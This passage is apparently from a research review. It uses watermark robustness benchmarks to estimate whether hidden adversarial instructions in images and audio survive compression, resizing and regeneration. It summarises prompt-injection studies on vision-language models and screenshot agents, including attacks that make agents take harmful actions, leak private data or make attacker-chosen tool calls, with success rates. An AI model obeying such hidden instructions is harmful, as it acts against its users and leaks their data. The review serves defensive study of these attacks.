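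This argument covers only perturbations that someone optimised for survival. Others may sit in the detail that a codec discards. For example, LISO hides data in an image by adjusting the image repeatedly until a network can read the data. *We Can Hide More Bits* (Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports that LISO's accuracy falls sharply under even mild compression. A version designed to withstand JPEG had a PSNR of only 19.7 dB, a typical change of about 26 levels per pixel. However, LISO hides far more data than a watermark does, so a signal that carries less might not need to be so visible.

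Optimisation also fits each signal to the distortions its designer chose. Bistroń and Piotrowski warn that a watermark may lose much of its accuracy under a distortion absent from its training. A benchmark result can therefore depend as much on which distortions were used in training as on how faint signals behave in general. Resizing could easily do more damage than compression to a watermark trained mainly on compression, but less damage than compression to a perturbation optimised mainly for resizing.

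Compression is hard to include in this kind of optimisation, which relies on calculating how a slight change to the image would alter the result. JPEG's rounding erases most slight changes, so the calculation gives almost no guidance. Watermark developers often train on a smooth approximation of JPEG instead. Training for the MBRS watermark switches at random between real compression, an approximation and no compression. A signal optimised on an approximation may do worse under real JPEG compression.

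Watermark designers can also train the detector, whereas someone who hides an instruction in an image normally cannot retrain the target model. Video Seal first trains the embedder and detector together, then keeps the embedder fixed and trains the detector further on distorted files. It reports better accuracy under video compression with no loss of image quality.

This advantage is not always large. Bistroń and Piotrowski tested watermarks that divide the image into blocks and store part of the payload in each. Their embedder had never trained on distorted images. When they trained only the detector on compressed images, it became worse at reading the payload, even at the compression settings used in training. In that design, training the detector could not make up for a badly placed signal.

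### Where the analogy fails

A watermark correlation detector can find a change of one level among variations of 20 because it has the exact pattern. A multimodal model has no copy of an attacker's pattern, so the attacker depends on whatever sensitivities the model has.

Some watermarks share this limitation because they are also made by adversarially attacking a fixed network. Petrov and colleagues credit the idea to a 2018 paper by Vukotić and others, and *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* later built on it. Because these watermarks are adversarial perturbations, their survival is the most relevant watermark evidence for unreadable perturbations. They are still easier to read than an injection, because the designer decides how to turn the network's output into bits and how many errors to tolerate.

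A multimodal model may read text damaged by compression, even if the text was never designed to survive it, because developers train these models to read letters, including badly printed ones.

Most watermarking systems treat the payload as meaningless bits (Evennou, Chappelier and Kijak, 2025, *Fast, Secure, and High-Capacity Image Watermarking with Autoencoded Text Vectors*). A 100-bit watermark has to work for any of 2¹⁰⁰ payloads. An attacker hiding an instruction needs only one outcome and may accept many wordings that lead to it.

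A block-based watermark becomes more fragile as it carries more bits, because each bit gets a smaller block. In Bistroń and Piotrowski's experiments with 256 × 256 images, a 64-bit payload had blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, while a 16,384-bit payload had blocks of 2 × 2. Compression tends to remove such fine detail, and even a slight shift moves blocks that small out of place. A perturbation that only has to trigger one response doesn't need to divide up the image like this. The nearest watermark equivalent is a zero-bit mark, which carries no message, and Bistroń and Piotrowski note that the strongest reported resistance to geometric changes comes from schemes of this kind. Accuracy figures for long payloads may therefore underestimate how well a perturbation survives.

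Watermark robustness may sometimes overestimate how well hidden instructions survive compression and resizing. A verifier can accept a 100-bit watermark with 26 bits wrong, but an instruction that depends on an exact name or number can fail because of one wrong character.

Many watermarks use a secret key to choose the pattern. Someone who tries an unrelated pattern gets a score near zero and learns nothing about where the mark is. The key makes targeted removal harder, but it makes no difference to JPEG compression, which treats marked and unmarked files the same way. Injections lack a key, but this is no reason to distrust predictions about ordinary processing.

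An injection has to work on a model that shares no secret with the attacker, and this matters for deliberate defences. A defender who runs that model can observe how a suspicious file affects it, while someone trying to remove a watermark often has no access to the detector.

### How much room an image has

Petrov and colleagues calculated how much hidden information an image can carry, which bears on whether compression can be relied on to leave no room for a hidden message. Every message needs its own version of the image, so the capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed versions. A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.57 million bits. If the PSNR must be at least 45 dB, a plain grey image can still carry roughly 500,000 bits. Processing such as resizing lowers the capacity further because it turns some versions into the same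 image.

For robustness, Petrov and colleagues considered cropping, rotation and a simplified form of JPEG, one at a time. Their main estimate is almost 100,000 bits even for the harshest crop. They also calculated a much more cautious lower bound at a PSNR of 42 dB:

| Transformation | Bits that still fit in a 256 × 256 image |
|---|---|
| Simplified JPEG at quality 10 | 26,757 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 14,676 |
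| Harshest crop, then rescaling | 904 |

Existing watermarks evidently carry far less data than they could. State-of-the-art ones typically carry 100 to 200 bits. To test whether the theoretical bounds were unrealistic, the researchers tried the easiest possible task, hiding data in a single grey image that nobody would process afterwards. Video Seal's design could not reliably carry 1,024 bits, but a scheme they built by hand carried 456,509 at 42 dB, close to the theoretical limit. They then trained Chunky Seal, a much larger version of Video Seal, on ordinary images. It carried 1,024 bits, four times as many as the original, with similar image quality and robustness.

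An instruction of 100 characters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 800 bits, which is less than the lowest figure in the table. Limited capacity is therefore a poor reason to expect compression or cropping to remove hidden instructions. But the bounds assume a reader that can tell every remaining version of the image apart, and a multimodal model may give the same answer to all of them. The bounds also ignore combinations of transformations, and PSNR is their only measure of visibility. Petrov and colleagues describe their main robustness estimates as heuristic, so the true capacity could be lower.

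### The proof that regeneration removes faint marks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, prove a limit that holds for every possible detector, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They study regeneration in three steps. Software converts the image into some representation, which can be the pixels themselves or a generative model's internal code. It adds random noise, then rebuilds a clean image from the result. If a detector wrongly flags a share *α* of unmarked images after this treatment, the share of marked images it misses is at least

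$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Δ is the total size of the mark (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes), *σ* is now the standard deviation of the added noise, and *L* measures how much the representation enlarges or shrinks the mark. In one test, *L* was at most 1 and *σ* was 1.16 times Δ. With those values, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can find at most about 7% of the marks.

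The ratio *L*Δ/*σ* plays the same role as the spread-spectrum score. In that example, the mark's total size was 1 × √10,000 = 100 and the picture's variation was 20, so the score was 5. Regeneration adds enough noise to make the ratio small. No later step can bring the mark back, because the rebuilt image contains no more information about the mark than the noisy version it came from.

The same argument applies to a hidden instruction read by a multimodal model, with the attacker's chosen output in place of a watermark detection. Suppose the model gives that output for one in a million regenerated copies of a clean image. With the values from the test, it would do so for at most about one in 20,000 regenerated copies of the perturbed image. For small perturbations, this is the strongest theoretical support for the claim that processing that removes watermarks also removes hidden instructions.

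The support depends heavily on *L*. If *L* were five times as large in the example above, the limit would rise from one in 20,000 to about one in three, which is too high to guarantee much. Zhao and colleagues examined existing watermarks and found that the representations inside generative models shrank them. But they warn that a mark could resist regeneration better if its designer aligned it with an adversarial perturbation, because neural networks can react strongly to such tiny changes. A perturbation computed against one model will not necessarily have a large *L* in another model's representation, though an adaptive attacker could try to create one that does.

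Adding noise directly to pixels avoids this problem because *L* is then exactly 1. But for the mark with a total size of 100, the same ratio requires noise with a standard deviation of 116 levels per pixel, enough to obscure most pictures. The proof covers a detector that knows the original image, so less noise may defeat a real detector. Zhao and colleagues also prove that if a generative model can restore a noisy unmarked image, it can restore the marked version almost as reliably. They do not prove that any particular model can restore an image from that much noise.

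The amount of noise may also help explain why DiffPure, which regenerates images with a diffusion model, did relatively little damage to watermarks in the WARP benchmark, since the theorem guarantees removal only when the noise is large compared with the mark. The theorem does not strictly cover variational autoencoders, a type of generative model whose noise depends on the image, but in tests by Zhao and colleagues they removed over 99% of three kinds of watermark.

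Large changes to an image are harder to remove. The researchers could remove StegaStamp, a more visible watermark with a PSNR of about 28.5 dB, only by using a diffusion model with a lot of noise. Tree-Ring, which changes the content of a generated image instead of adding a faint pattern, also resisted removal. Legible text in an image has more in common with these two watermarks than with a faint pattern. A good generative model may redraw the letters as part of the picture.

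## What watermark benchmarks measured

A watermark benchmark applies the same changes to files marked by different methods and records how often each method's detector still finds or reads its mark. Benchmarks now cover dozens of methods, so they can show whether faint signals tend to fail in a common order. If watermarks don't share such an order, they provide no general result for predicting which hidden instructions will survive.

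### Ways to defeat a watermark

Most attacks on watermarks belong to one of six types, and each has a rough counterpart for hidden instructions:

| Type | What happens to the file | Counterpart for a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Compression, blur, noise or a brightness change weakens the mark | Routine compression of an upload |
| Geometric change | Rotation, cropping or shifting moves the mark | Cropping or resizing of an upload |
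| Regeneration | A generative model rebuilds the picture, often without the mark | A defence that rebuilds every upload |
| Adversarial removal | Someone computes a small change that makes the detector fail | A defence computed against a particular signal |
| Re-embedding | Someone adds a second watermark over the first | Two faint signals in one file |
| Forgery | Someone alters an unmarked file so that the detector accepts it as marked | The injection itself |

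Distortion and geometric change happen constantly without hostile intent. The other four are usually deliberate, although a person who edits a picture with a generative model may remove its watermark by accident. Forgery most resembles an injection, because both require an outsider to make a signal that works on a system someone else built.

### Three watermarks in WAVES

*WAVES* (An, Ding et al., 2024) was the first substantial benchmark of modern image watermarks. It tested three quite different methods. StegaStamp adds a pattern to a finished image. Stable Signature retrains the last stage of an image generator so that everything it produces carries a mark. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise a generator starts from.

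The researchers applied 26 attacks at a range of strengths to pictures from three collections. These are some of the average true positive rates, at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 93% | 79% | 99.8% |
| Blur | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Rotation | 38% | 59% | 36% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33% | 99.5% | 54% |
| One regeneration with a diffusion model | 61% | 0.1% | 94% |
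| Four regenerations | 44% | 0% | 91% |

Cropping barely affected Stable Signature but made two thirds of the Tree-Ring marks undetectable. Regeneration removed nearly all the Stable Signature marks but few of the StegaStamp marks. The attacks therefore ranked differently by damage for each of the three watermarks. Comparisons between rows need some care because the attacks were not equally severe. The blur tests harmed picture quality far more than the JPEG tests did.

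Stable Signature is vulnerable to regeneration because its mark comes from the generator's decoder, the part that turns internal numbers into pixels, and regeneration substitutes a different decoder that adds no mark. In *WAVES*, a single regeneration pass hid more than a third of the Tree-Ring marks, which conflicts with the earlier finding by Zhao and colleagues that Tree-Ring resists regeneration.

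### Thirty-two watermarks in WARP

The WARP benchmark by Abud and colleagues is more recent and much broader. It covers 32 methods, of which 26 mark finished pictures and 6 are part of an image generator. It applies 34 attacks to 1,000 pictures from each of two collections, with the false positive rate set at one in 10,000.

Many modern methods tolerated moderate JPEG compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops, but strong JPEG compression was still a threat. Rotation by 30 degrees defeated many methods that coped well with compression and noise, and regeneration did the most damage to marks added to finished pictures. Across a large group of methods, the attacks therefore follow a rough order of severity, though individual methods depart from it.

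Part of this order reflects training. Abud and colleagues attribute the tolerance of compression and blur to developers training their systems on a broad range of distortions. The oldest methods in the benchmark, which use fixed mathematical transforms instead of trained networks, read their payloads little better than chance under most attacks beyond mild compression. The benchmark therefore shows that designers can make a faint signal survive moderate JPEG compression, but not that faint signals generally survive it.

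Regeneration with FLUX, a recent image generator, was among the most destructive attacks. It replaces most of the picture's fine content, so little of the original mark is left. The regenerated pictures still look good, and they scored at or near the top on quality measures that don't use the original. Measures that compare the two versions showed a large difference. Watermarks embedded during image generation, especially Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, survived regeneration much better than marks added afterwards.

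Two of the regeneration attacks were image editors. One, InstructPix2Pix, changes a picture according to a written request, so it can remove a watermark as a side effect of an ordinary edit. Robust-Wide, a watermark designed to survive such edits, was the most consistently robust of the methods that mark finished pictures, against both distortions and deliberate attacks.

StegaStamp had the highest overall robustness in that group, but it also made the most visible changes. InvisMark was the least visible, with a PSNR of about 50 dB, and was still fairly robust on average, but its errors rose steeply under even light JPEG compression. An average over dozens of attacks can therefore be a poor guide to how well a watermark survives in a pipeline that compresses every upload.

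### Payload size

More bits can help a detector even if they don't make the individual bits sturdier. Kazempourradi and colleagues worked out how many bits can be wrong before a payload fails their one-in-a-million test:

| Payload | Bits that may be wrong | Share of payload |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2 | 6% |
| 100 bits | 26 | 26% |
| 256 bits | 89 | 35% |
| 1,024 bits | 435 | 42% |

A long payload can therefore lose a larger share of its bits and still be detected. The 30-bit watermark HiDDeN shows the disadvantage of a short payload. In WARP, its average detection rate was 82% when the researchers allowed one false alarm in ten, but 1% when they allowed one in a hundred million.

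This advantage is limited because all the bits share one image. In WARP, ChunkySeal, which carries 1,024 bits, did no better than PixelSeal or Video Seal, which carry 256 each.

### Two marks in one picture

To study re-embedding, Abud and colleagues used each of the 26 methods that watermark finished pictures to attack all 32 watermarks. Most marks withstood a second mark from a different method. A second mark from the same method usually erased the first, unless the two used different secret keys. Adding a second mark had almost no effect on watermarks built into a generator.

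The damage depended on more than the strength of the second mark. PIMoG, a trained method, erased the mark from an older method called DWT-DCT-SVD, but that mark survived StegaStamp, which is generally the more disruptive of the two. The researchers suggest that two marks interfere more when they use the same range of coarse and fine detail. Since most faint signals of different designs can share a picture, there is little reason to expect a platform's watermark to disrupt an instruction hidden in the same file.

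### The effect of picture size

Abud and colleagues repeated their tests on image collections ranging from 299 × 299 to 2040 × 1300 pixels. The methods ranked in nearly the same order, but the average detection rate rose from 59% for the smallest images to 73% for the largest. The share of wrong bits after JPEG compression at quality 50 was also lower for the largest images, at 7% compared with 20% for the smallest.

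This happens because the benchmark computes and reads marks at a reduced size, usually 224 to 512 pixels. Software shrinks a copy of the picture to that size, computes the mark, and enlarges the mark to fit the original. The detector later shrinks the compressed picture to the same size, which averages out much of the fine compression damage but leaves the coarse mark mostly intact.

These results are hard to apply to hidden instructions because much of the watermarks' tolerance of resizing comes from their coarse design and may not extend to faint signals made in other ways. When a model's software shrinks a picture, it averages out compression damage, which can help a watermark survive. But a perturbation computed at the picture's full size may consist of fine detail, which shrinking also averages out.

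### Compression and resizing of marked pictures

Kazempourradi and colleagues focused on routine processing. They tested 25 image, 7 audio and 7 video configurations, each a single watermark at one strength, on 85 pictures, 46 audio clips and 6 short videos. They work for a company that develops provenance software, but none of the watermarks were the company's own.

Their main image test was JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting on sharing platforms. In this table, "detected" means that the payload passed the one-in-a-million test, and "fully read" means that the whole payload was correct, after error correction where the method has it:

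| Watermark | Payload | PSNR | Bits correct | Detected | Fully read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSeal, reduced strength | 256 bits | 48.3 dB | 98.8% | 100% | 32% |
| PixelSeal, default | 256 bits | 45.9 dB | 99.8% | 100% | 77% |
| TrustMark-P | 100 bits | 49.4 dB | 99.0% | 100% | 98% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 bits | 42.1 dB | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| InvisMark | 100 bits | 50.1 dB | 91.9% | 100% | 0% |
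| ChunkySeal | 1,024 bits | 44.4 dB | 93.4% | 94% | 4% |
| DWT-DCT | 64 bits | 39.3 dB | 51.8% | 1% | 0% |

DWT-DCT changes the picture more than any other watermark in the table, yet JPEG compression destroyed it almost completely. TrustMark-P is about ten decibels fainter but kept 99% of its bits. Where a signal is embedded and how it is decoded can evidently matter more than its strength.

The detector found InvisMark in every picture but never read the whole payload, so whether the watermark survived depends on the definition of survival. A verifier who only wants to confirm a known payload would call it robust, but it would be useless to someone who needs to learn an unknown payload from the picture.

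Averages also hide differences between pictures. The weaker version of PixelSeal got 1.2% of bits wrong. If those errors were spread at random, only about 5% of its 256-bit payloads would be error-free. The actual share was 32%, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the pictures. The small pictures in the Kodak collection were the hardest for most trained methods because they have fewer pixels per bit.

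A watermark's strength matters a great deal near the point of failure. PixelSeal lost 9.3% of its bits to JPEG at a PSNR of 51.6 dB but 1.2% at 48.3 dB, although the typical change per pixel was less than 50% larger. A test at a single perturbation strength could easily fall on one side of such a threshold and make the signal look more or less fragile than it is.

Of the 25 image configurations, 18 kept at least 95% of their bits after JPEG compression on every image collection and met the researchers' licensing and false-positive requirements. All 18 also survived WebP compression at qualities 80 and 60, bicubic downscaling to three-quarters and half size, mild blur, and brightness changes.

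Cropping was much harder to survive. When the researchers kept only the central half of each image's width and height, TrustMark-Q and Video Seal fell to chance, with 51% and 50% of bits correct. PixelSeal got 83% correct, and Watermark Anything, which detects marked regions separately, got 96%. In a tougher series of 35 changes that included rotations, overlays and simulated screenshots, TrustMark-Q recovered the correct payload from 62% of altered copies. Even a 5-degree rotation or a border around the picture could stop the detector from lining up with the mark.

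### Audio marks in the waveform

The audio methods in this benchmark add a faint sound to the recording. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured its strength by SNR and its effect on speech by PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.6. The bit accuracies are for MP3 at 128 kilobits per second, their main audio test:

| Watermark | Payload | SNR | PESQ | Bits correct after MP3 |
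|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal, base model | 16 bits | 27.3 dB | 4.44 | 99.7% |
| AudioSeal, streaming model at half strength | 16 bits | 32.9 dB | 4.55 | 99.6% |
| WavMark | 16 bits | 36.3 dB | 4.15 | 100% |
| SilentCipher | 40 bits | 44.5 dB | 4.59 | 100% |

AudioSeal and WavMark also kept at least 99.5% of their bits after AAC compression at 64 kilobits per second. The recording is about 540 times as powerful as the mark at 27.3 dB, and about 28,000 times as powerful at 44.5 dB.

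An adversarial perturbation with an SNR of 30 dB would thus be about as strong as an ordinary audio watermark, but it could be more noticeable because SNR ignores where in the sound the change falls. WavMark, for example, has a better SNR than AudioSeal but a worse PESQ score. In the same paper, the researchers altered 60 music tracks so that CLAP, a network that describes the content of audio, no longer matched them to the originals. This worked on every track at a median SNR of 43 dB, close to the faintest watermark in the table. They did not report whether the effect survives compression.

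Resampling revealed a difference between the two AudioSeal models that MP3 compression did not. After conversion to 8 kHz and back, the base model's watermark kept 99.9% of its bits, while the streaming model's fell to chance. The base model puts most of its watermark below about 2 kHz, and the streaming model puts most of its watermark between 4 and 6 kHz. Audio sampled at 8 kHz can't represent anything above 4 kHz. This is the clearest case where knowing the pipeline is enough to predict the result without a test. Any perturbation between 4 and 6 kHz would be lost in the same conversion, whatever its purpose.

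Audio watermarks did badly under harsher conditions. In a series of 20 changes that included adding background music and cutting excerpts, AudioSeal's exact payload survived in 24% of cases. It survived none of the changes in pitch, tempo or speed in that series.

### Audio marks in a neural codec's representation

A neural codec such as EnCodec rebuilds a recording from a compact internal representation, so it may drop a faint sound that MP3 would keep. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, tried putting the watermark inside that representation. Their system, DeltaMark, encodes a recording with EnCodec, adds a pattern to the resulting numbers and turns them back into sound with the ordinary decoder. A given 16-bit payload produces the same pattern for every recording.

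They compared DeltaMark with AudioSeal and WavMark on 2,000 three-second speech clips. In this table, "fully read" means that the detector found the mark and read all 16 bits correctly:

| EnCodec treatment | DeltaMark detected | DeltaMark fully read | AudioSeal detected | AudioSeal fully read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 kbps, once | 99.9% | 84.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 24 kbps, twice | 98.5% | 60.6% | 88.4% | 20.4% |
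| 24 kbps, three times | 94.9% | 40.4% | 39.3% | 4.0% |
| 24 kbps, four times | 89.3% | 24.6% | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| 6 kbps, once | 92.5% | 37.0% | 60.5% | 0.1% |

The two systems are equally easy to detect after one pass at 24 kbps, but not after repeated passes or at a lower bitrate. A single test at 24 kbps would have missed this difference. WavMark had a perfect score after MP3 in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, but was never detected after EnCodec at any setting. Its strict detection rule requires an exact match with a fixed 16-bit pattern, but the contrast still shows that a result for one codec may reveal little about another.

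The comparison favours DeltaMark in two ways. Its detector was more permissive, with a false positive rate of 2.8% after four passes against 0% for AudioSeal. Its audio is also much further from the original, with a scale-invariant SNR (SNR that ignores overall loudness) of 8.8 dB against AudioSeal's 27.2 dB. Most of that distortion comes from EnCodec, which scores 9.1 dB without any mark. But when Brulec and colleagues compared the marked audio with EnCodec's unmarked output, the SNR was still only 15.5 dB. On that measure, DeltaMark's signal is about 15 times as powerful relative to its recording as AudioSeal's, which may explain part of its advantage.

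Watermark strength doesn't fully explain why DeltaMark survives compression. The researchers passed DeltaMark's patterns and random patterns of the same size through EnCodec at 24 kbps and measured how much of each remained in its original direction. DeltaMark's patterns retained 46%, compared with 24% for the random patterns. A version of DeltaMark trained without EnCodec compression was still detected 87% of the time after four passes. Both results suggest that training aligned the patterns with directions in the representation that EnCodec tends to keep.

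DeltaMark's advantage extended to some other codecs. After compression with DAC, a neural codec that DeltaMark was not trained on, its detection rate was 97 to 99.5%, depending on the setting, while AudioSeal's was 55 to 91%. But AudioSeal recovered the complete payload more often at the two milder settings. TiCodec, another neural codec, reduced DeltaMark to 7% and AudioSeal to zero. AudioSeal did better with MP3 and AAC, reading every payload while DeltaMark read about 97%.

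A signal's robustness to compression therefore depends on the codec. If adversarial perturbations behave like these watermarks, their survival should depend on whether the codec in the pipeline keeps the features that carry them, and a result for MP3 would be poor evidence about a model that encodes its audio input with a neural codec.

### What the detector contributes

These benchmarks score each watermark together with its own detector. Rotation, for example, can lower a score by misaligning the watermark with the detector, even though most of the watermark remains in the image. DWSF and MaskWM include steps that find the correct alignment, and they withstand rotation better than most. SyncSeal, a separate system, can restore the alignment for watermarks that lack such a step.

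Audio detectors also search for the mark. MP3 and AAC encoders can delay a recording slightly, which would disrupt a detector that checks for the mark only at an exact moment. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded their compressed clips with and without correcting the delay, and AudioSeal and WavMark did equally well both ways because of this search. A multimodal model has no procedure for locating an attacker's perturbation, so it reacts to a shifted version only if its normal processing happens to tolerate the shift.

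A detector can also make more errors when the signal is too strong. After H.264 video compression, Video Seal's detector recovered every bit of a moderately strong watermark, but only 95% of the bits when the watermark was nearly three times as strong. The researchers note that the codec also damages strong watermarks, and that the detector was not trained on any this strong. The test used only six videos, so it is weak evidence against the rule that a stronger signal always survives better.

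Results can also vary between computers. Two machines with different processors decoded the same compressed videos to identical frames, but converted the colours to red, green and blue slightly differently. This changed one or two of the 256 bits in 2 of the 12 videos. The effect is tiny for a watermark with many bits to spare, but a perturbation that barely crosses a decision boundary would have less margin for such differences.

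### Attackers who target the detector

Good scores under JPEG or MP3 compression do not measure security, as Kazempourradi and colleagues say of their own watermark results. WARP's most efficient attack, WMForger, computes a change specifically to remove a watermark. Nearly all the methods tested against it at increasing strengths, including several that withstand compression well, began to do no better than chance within the same narrow range of visible damage. Only DCT CAISS, an older spread-spectrum method, held up, never losing more than about 35% of its bits. WARP includes a few attacks built for a single watermark, such as a network designed to remove TrustMark, but it does not cover attacks fully adapted to the method they target. Abud and colleagues warn that such attacks could give different results.

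An attack computed on one network often fails on another. *WAVES* (An and colleagues) altered watermarked images so that general-purpose image networks would represent them differently, then tested whether watermark detectors still worked. Tree-Ring's average detection rate fell to 45% when the attack used the same encoder as its detector, but was 89% when the attack used a different but related encoder. Stable Signature and StegaStamp, whose detectors have little in common with any of these networks, stayed above 99%.

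Forging a watermark was harder than removing one. An and colleagues trained a substitute detector to tell Tree-Ring pictures from unmarked ones, then used it to compute changes that would hide real marks or make unmarked pictures pass as marked. The changes hid about half the real marks but failed to make the real detector accept unmarked pictures. Removing a mark only required disturbing the detector's internal representation in some way, whereas forging one required reproducing a precise pattern. An injection is more like forgery, because the attacker usually needs a particular response rather than just any error. How easily researchers remove watermarks is therefore a poor guide to how easily an attacker could plant an instruction.

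WARP includes two methods that can forge watermarks but scores them only on removal. The best forgery figures in these benchmarks come from attacks on fingerprints, compact descriptions of pictures that a registry uses to recognise copies. With full access to the fingerprinting networks, Kazempourradi and colleagues changed unrelated pictures by at most four levels per pixel to make them match a chosen registry entry. This worked for 87% of pictures with one copy-detection network and 60% with another. With OpenCLIP, a general-purpose image network, it worked for only 5%, even with changes up to twice as large. They did not compress or resize the altered pictures before testing them, so these rates are for files that reach the network intact.

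## Experiments on image perturbations under compression and resizing

Researchers have hidden instructions in images since 2023, but few have tested whether the instructions survive ordinary processing. Most existing tests use older open models and perturbations much stronger than a typical watermark.

### The first demonstrations

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) shows that altered images and recordings can steer two small open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. The models either gave an answer the researchers had chosen or followed a hidden instruction for the rest of the conversation, and they could still discuss what the picture showed. Putting the instruction in the picture as ordinary text did not work on these models. The researchers had white-box access, meaning they could inspect a model's internals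 and calculate how each pixel affected its output. They did not limit the size of the changes or compress the files, so the experiments do not show how faint or durable the signal can be.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, measured success at several distortion budgets. A distortion budget limits how far each colour value in the image may change, out of 255 levels. They too had white-box access, to a larger version of LLaVA. In one test, the image had to make the model output an exact phrase, whatever the user asked. In another, the model had to answer questions as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome, which is closer to following an instruction. The PSNR column gives the value if every pixel changes by the full amount:

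| Largest change | Lowest possible PSNR | Exact phrase | Eiffel Tower in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 42 dB | 0% | 0% |
| 4 levels | 36 dB | 94% | 0% |
| 8 levels | 30 dB | 99% | 5% |
| 16 levels | 24 dB | 99% | 10% |
| 32 levels | 18 dB | 100% | 40% |

The same false claim worked every time the researchers typed it as text. The watermarks that best withstood JPEG compression in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues had PSNRs of about 42 to 50 dB. Perturbations that faint failed in this experiment even without compression, so its results can't be used to compare how well watermarks and perturbations survive at equal visibility.

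Bailey and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of JPEG compression and added noise. The most durable signals were square patches that the researchers could fill freely but that had to work anywhere in the picture. These withstood heavy compression, but they had to cover about half the image to work reliably, and they developed recognisable features such as letters and objects. This supports the claim about properties, since strong, coarse features also help watermarks survive, but it is weak evidence about signals that people would not notice.

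None of the exact-phrase perturbations computed on LLaVA worked on BLIP-2, or vice versa. Even an image that controlled two models at once had a 0% success rate on a third.

### Findings on newer models

Later work extended these attacks to agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren et al., 2025) altered only one region of the screen, and the agent's software resized the whole screenshot before the model received it. The researchers allowed for this resizing when they computed the perturbation, and the agents still carried out harmful actions, even with new user requests and screen layouts. This also supports the claim about properties, since both watermark designers and attackers can make a signal survive a particular transformation if they know about it in advance. The attack again required white-box access.

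Preprocessing weakened the attack much more in an experiment where the attacker had no such access. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, attacked LLaVA-Next-72B with perturbations computed on other networks, including a smaller relative of that model. The target had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and it was wrong 9% of the time on unaltered pictures. With a budget of 16 levels, perturbations added to the original picture raised the error rate to 14–16%, while those added after preprocessing raised it to 25–33%.

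Preprocessing seems to have removed most of the effect, although adding the perturbation after preprocessing also gave the attacker more freedom. Most modern watermarks in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues survived shrinking to half size. If resizing caused the loss in Zhu's experiment, the result weakens the claim about removal, because similar processing would erase the perturbation but not most of the watermarks.

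Few of these perturbations made the model give the answer the attacker chose. At the same budget, the model named the attacker's breed 4.8% of the time when the perturbation was in the original picture. If its errors on unaltered pictures were spread evenly across the wrong breeds, it would name any given wrong breed about 3% of the time.

Current commercial models are even harder to control this way. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open models. The user asked an ordinary question about a document, and the attacker wanted the model to reveal private information or make an exact call to a software tool. Of the three kinds of perturbation tested, all computed on other models, two never worked and the third worked at most 10% of the time on any model. One of the two that never worked had no limit on the size of the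 change and used full-resolution pictures, so neither faintness nor low resolution explains its failure.

Visible text was much more effective. When Chen and colleagues adapted the wording to each model's replies, the three commercial models made the attacker's exact tool call in 47 to 85% of cases. This nearly reverses the 2023 results, in which models followed instructions hidden in perturbations but not those in visible text. The change is partly because newer models are better at following instructions written in images. Zhu found that several large models acted on such text, while small models could transcribe it but did not act on it.

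Outsiders also lack the access needed to compute a perturbation directly on a commercial model, so these models may still be vulnerable to someone who has it. For now, perturbations that fail even before compression or resizing give no evidence for or against any of the three claims about prediction, because they have no success rate for compression to reduce.

### A perturbation that changes the task

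The most detailed compression results for a targeted perturbation come from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*. They altered only the image, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels. The attack counted as successful when the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. In one set of tests, the user asked whether any cutlery was visible, and the attacker wanted the model to answer as if asked which animal was in the picture.

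The researchers tested two versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2, BLIVA and Qwen2.5-VL. The attacker knew the user's question and the original picture but had no access to the target model, so the attacker computed the perturbation on a different open model. The researchers also tested perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP against those same models, which amounts to white-box access.

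The table gives average success rates for perturbations computed on one version of MiniGPT-4. The averages cover that model and four others, on three collections of pictures:

| Processing | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| JPEG at quality 75 | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| Random rotation, up to 15 degrees | 17% | 29% | 24% |

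On the same MiniGPT-4 version used to compute the perturbation, the success rate on MSCOCO pictures fell from 100% to 12.75% after JPEG compression and to 13.73% after random resizing and padding, so poor transfer between models does not explain the drop.

These results weaken the claim about ranking. Most modern watermarks tolerate JPEG compression at quality 75, while rotation defeats many of them, but here JPEG did the most damage on all three collections. This is probably because Yang and colleagues optimised the perturbation to withstand scaling, rotation, blur, noise and brightness changes, but not JPEG compression, which watermark developers usually train for. The order of damage may therefore depend more on what each designer prepared for than on any general difference between the transformations. Even with this optimisation, resizing and rotation still removed most of the perturbation's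 effect.

The results also fit the claim about removal poorly. This perturbation mostly did not survive JPEG compression, though a developer who saw watermarks survive it at quality 75 might have expected it to. Compression did not remove the perturbation completely, since success after JPEG ranged from 6 to 25%, depending on the model and the collection. Chance probably does not explain all of the remaining successes. On MSCOCO, a defence that hides random pixels and takes a majority vote over several answers cut success to 1% or less, so accidental successes must be rare there.

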